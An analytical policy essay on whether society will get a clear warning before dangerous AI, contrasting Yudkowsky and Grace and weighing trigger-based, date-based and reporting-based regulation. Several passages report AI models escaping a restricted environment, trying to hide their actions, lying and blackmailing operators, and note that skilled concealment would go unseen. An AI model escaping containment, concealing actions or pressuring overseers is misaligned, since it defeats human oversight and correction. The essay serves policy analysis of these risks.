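Some people who put off work on AI risk expect that a clear sign will eventually show everyone that it is time to start. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no such sign would come.

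Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that people do not want to look frightened, so they act calm while checking how others react, and everyone sees only calm faces.

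A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish leaving the building. Yudkowsky thinks that nothing short of artificial general intelligence itself will have this effect.

Even inventors can misjudge how close they are to succeeding, and people outside the leading project know less than they do. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

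People can also explain away any milestone. The goals researchers reach first tend to be the ones that turn out to need the least intelligence. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about how close general intelligence was.

Expert forecasts are often poorly thought through as well. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. In one survey, researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it happening within 44 years, but those asked about every occupation gave even odds within 121 years. A reader of the essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have led them to give later dates.

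Yudkowsky also doubts that a warning would make institutions competent. He argues that a government that handles a danger badly now will probably handle the next warning badly too, which he calls the "law of continued failure". COVID-19 offers some support for this. Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as the pandemic's cause, yet by August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide.

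Yudkowsky objects to waiting for a sign that nobody has specified, not to every delay. If people learned that aliens would land in thirty years, he would expect anyone proposing to wait to have a schedule of what to start and when. A good if-then commitment is such a schedule.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, agrees in *Beyond Fire Alarms* that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious in groups, but denies that they usually need an alarm to overcome this fear, even in a fire.

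People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

Grace thinks concern usually grows in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each person who takes the danger seriously makes it less embarrassing for the next. Concern about climate change, the ozone layer and early genetic engineering all grew without a single moment when everyone agreed. People can therefore act at any point as evidence builds, while correcting for the pressure to appear relaxed.

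People can also build fire alarms. Grace suspects that fire alarms work partly through authority, because a school or an employer has decided in advance that everyone must leave. Someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency does not look frightened, and those who later follow it have a reason to leave other than fear. This is a good reason to set triggers early and have outsiders write them.

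Grace is more convincing about how people come to take a danger seriously. But concern that builds gradually still has to grow faster than the danger, and Grace concedes that it is not obvious that it will. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to spend years arguing. If AI research accelerated tenfold, even a healthy public debate might be too slow.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

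Yudkowsky predicted that even near the end, sceptics would confidently point out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. As he expected, experts still disagree about how close the danger is.

But concern has also grown in the way Grace described. After the July breach, other developers disclosed incidents and legislators wrote stronger bills. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 is a small exception to the law of continued failure. Other people changed their positions less. After the breach, Mission Local contacted the eight members of Congress who had urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047. Most declined to comment or did not reply, and two said they had no regrets.

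The incidents show that AI systems can misbehave visibly before they can cause a catastrophe. That makes further warnings more likely than some early theorists thought. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its restricted environment. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher.

Known incidents are weaker evidence that a warning will come before the worst danger, because they include only the ones somebody caught. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions and failed, which suggests that models of mid-2026 were poor at concealment. A model that was good at concealment would leave the same public record as one that behaved well.

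### How each strategy fails

If no warning comes, a government following wait-and-see regulation never acts, and each year without one seems to confirm that waiting was right. In the earlier cost example, if the danger is 10% likely and there is no chance of a warning, waiting costs about 100 and acting immediately costs 40.

An if-then commitment instead fails when the developer keeps testing, finds nothing, and so never puts the planned safeguards in place. The developer may even cite never having reached the threshold as evidence of safety.

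If no warning comes, a pre-drafted policy goes unused, its definitions become outdated, and the staff who understood it move to other jobs. A late warning is only slightly better, because legislators may pass the policy within days, but hiring people to enforce it still takes months.

### Rules that start on a date

Legislators can remove the need for a warning by setting a date for restrictions to begin. For example, a law passed in 2027 might ban fully automated AI research from July 2028 unless a developer had shown a regulator that its work was safe. The ban would take effect even if no warning had come by then.

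Such a rule may be easier to pass while the date it takes effect is distant, but lobbying against it would be strongest just before that date, and legislators could vote for a delay. The regulator would also need to say beforehand what evidence of safety would be enough. If no available method could show that a system was safe, the rule would be a ban, and legislators should know that when they vote.

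The main drawback is that the rule would restrict safe systems too. If the danger is 10% likely, the restrictions would be unnecessary nine times in ten. The rule can still be worthwhile if it guards against a catastrophe, as in the cost example, but not if the danger is only 1% likely.

Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, has suggested that developers should have to prove their models are safe before release, as drug companies do with drugs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that an improvised version would have unclear standards and disputed legal authority, and that approval might then depend on a company's relations with the government. They also point out that release rules don't cover models that companies use internally, so a date-based rule would have to cover internal research.

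### Earlier triggers

A developer or regulator can set the trigger lower so that it takes effect sooner. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Either measure could reveal an acceleration before it produced a dangerous model.

Lower triggers cause more false alarms, and the number can be large when few models are dangerous. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous. A strict trigger catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so on average it gives one true alarm and about five false ones. A lower trigger catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, so it gives 1.8 true alarms and about 20 false ones. The lower trigger therefore adds about 18 false alarms for each extra dangerous model it catches.

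If every alarm stopped a release for months, companies would soon demand a higher threshold for raising one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins treat the June 2026 restrictions on Mythos, which officials lifted within weeks, as an overreaction. The best compromise is probably to respond to early warnings with less disruptive steps, such as closer monitoring and a report to the regulator, and to halt a release only on stronger evidence.

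### Deliberate demonstrations

Researchers can also try to produce the warning themselves by showing in a controlled setting what a model would do if it had the chance. A good demonstration harms nobody, and other researchers can repeat it.

So far, such demonstrations have persuaded few people outside the field. Yudkowsky and Soares list experiments in which models lied, tried to escape or blackmailed their operators, and describe the response as a collective shrug. Critics could say the researchers had contrived the situations. Arnold and Llerena think the July breach struck many observers as more real because it harmed an uninvolved company.

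Demonstrations can also be dangerous, since the July breach began as a test. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring some tests to run on networks with no physical connection to the internet, which makes them safer but slower and less realistic. A demonstration can be a false alarm too, if the model behaves badly only because of how researchers set up the experiment.

### Producing and disclosing evidence

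Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show a security failure. This would apply even if nobody was hurt or the model was unreleased. Regulators could update the list of reportable incidents and investigate when a summary was not enough. Chan and colleagues add that outside auditors might work inside some companies, as government inspectors do at US nuclear plants.

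The least burdensome reports are the easiest to justify, but even they can backfire. If a company has to report whatever its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set a minimum and let companies combine or anonymise some reports. They accept that most incidents do not need a report within days, since staff may be busy containing the problem. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California generally allows 15 days.

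False alarms do less harm here than under any rule that stops a release, but officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss the important one. Reports also help only if they reach someone who can act. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how agencies share what they learn about models used internally, because the federal government would usually lead the response to a national security threat.

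### Measures worth taking now

Governments can take some measures now without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Barnett and Scher think building their "Off Switch" should be uncontroversial, even while people disagree about whether to use it. Chan and colleagues suggest a more limited version, in which data centres and AI companies prepare to pause particular research workloads.

Building the means to halt AI development would still be controversial. Governments would need to monitor powerful chips around the world, and a government with that power could slow every company except one it favoured. Barnett and Scher list difficulty and slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of their plan, and rate its risk of locking in a harmful political order as moderate. Being able to halt development also wouldn't help against a danger nobody had noticed, unless a rule required a halt on a set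 date.

Defences against particular harms need less agreement. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend watching for new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a virus. These measures cost money every year, and screening will sometimes delay a legitimate scientist's order. But surveillance and stockpiles would also help in a natural pandemic, so much of the spending would be worthwhile even if no one used AI to make a weapon.
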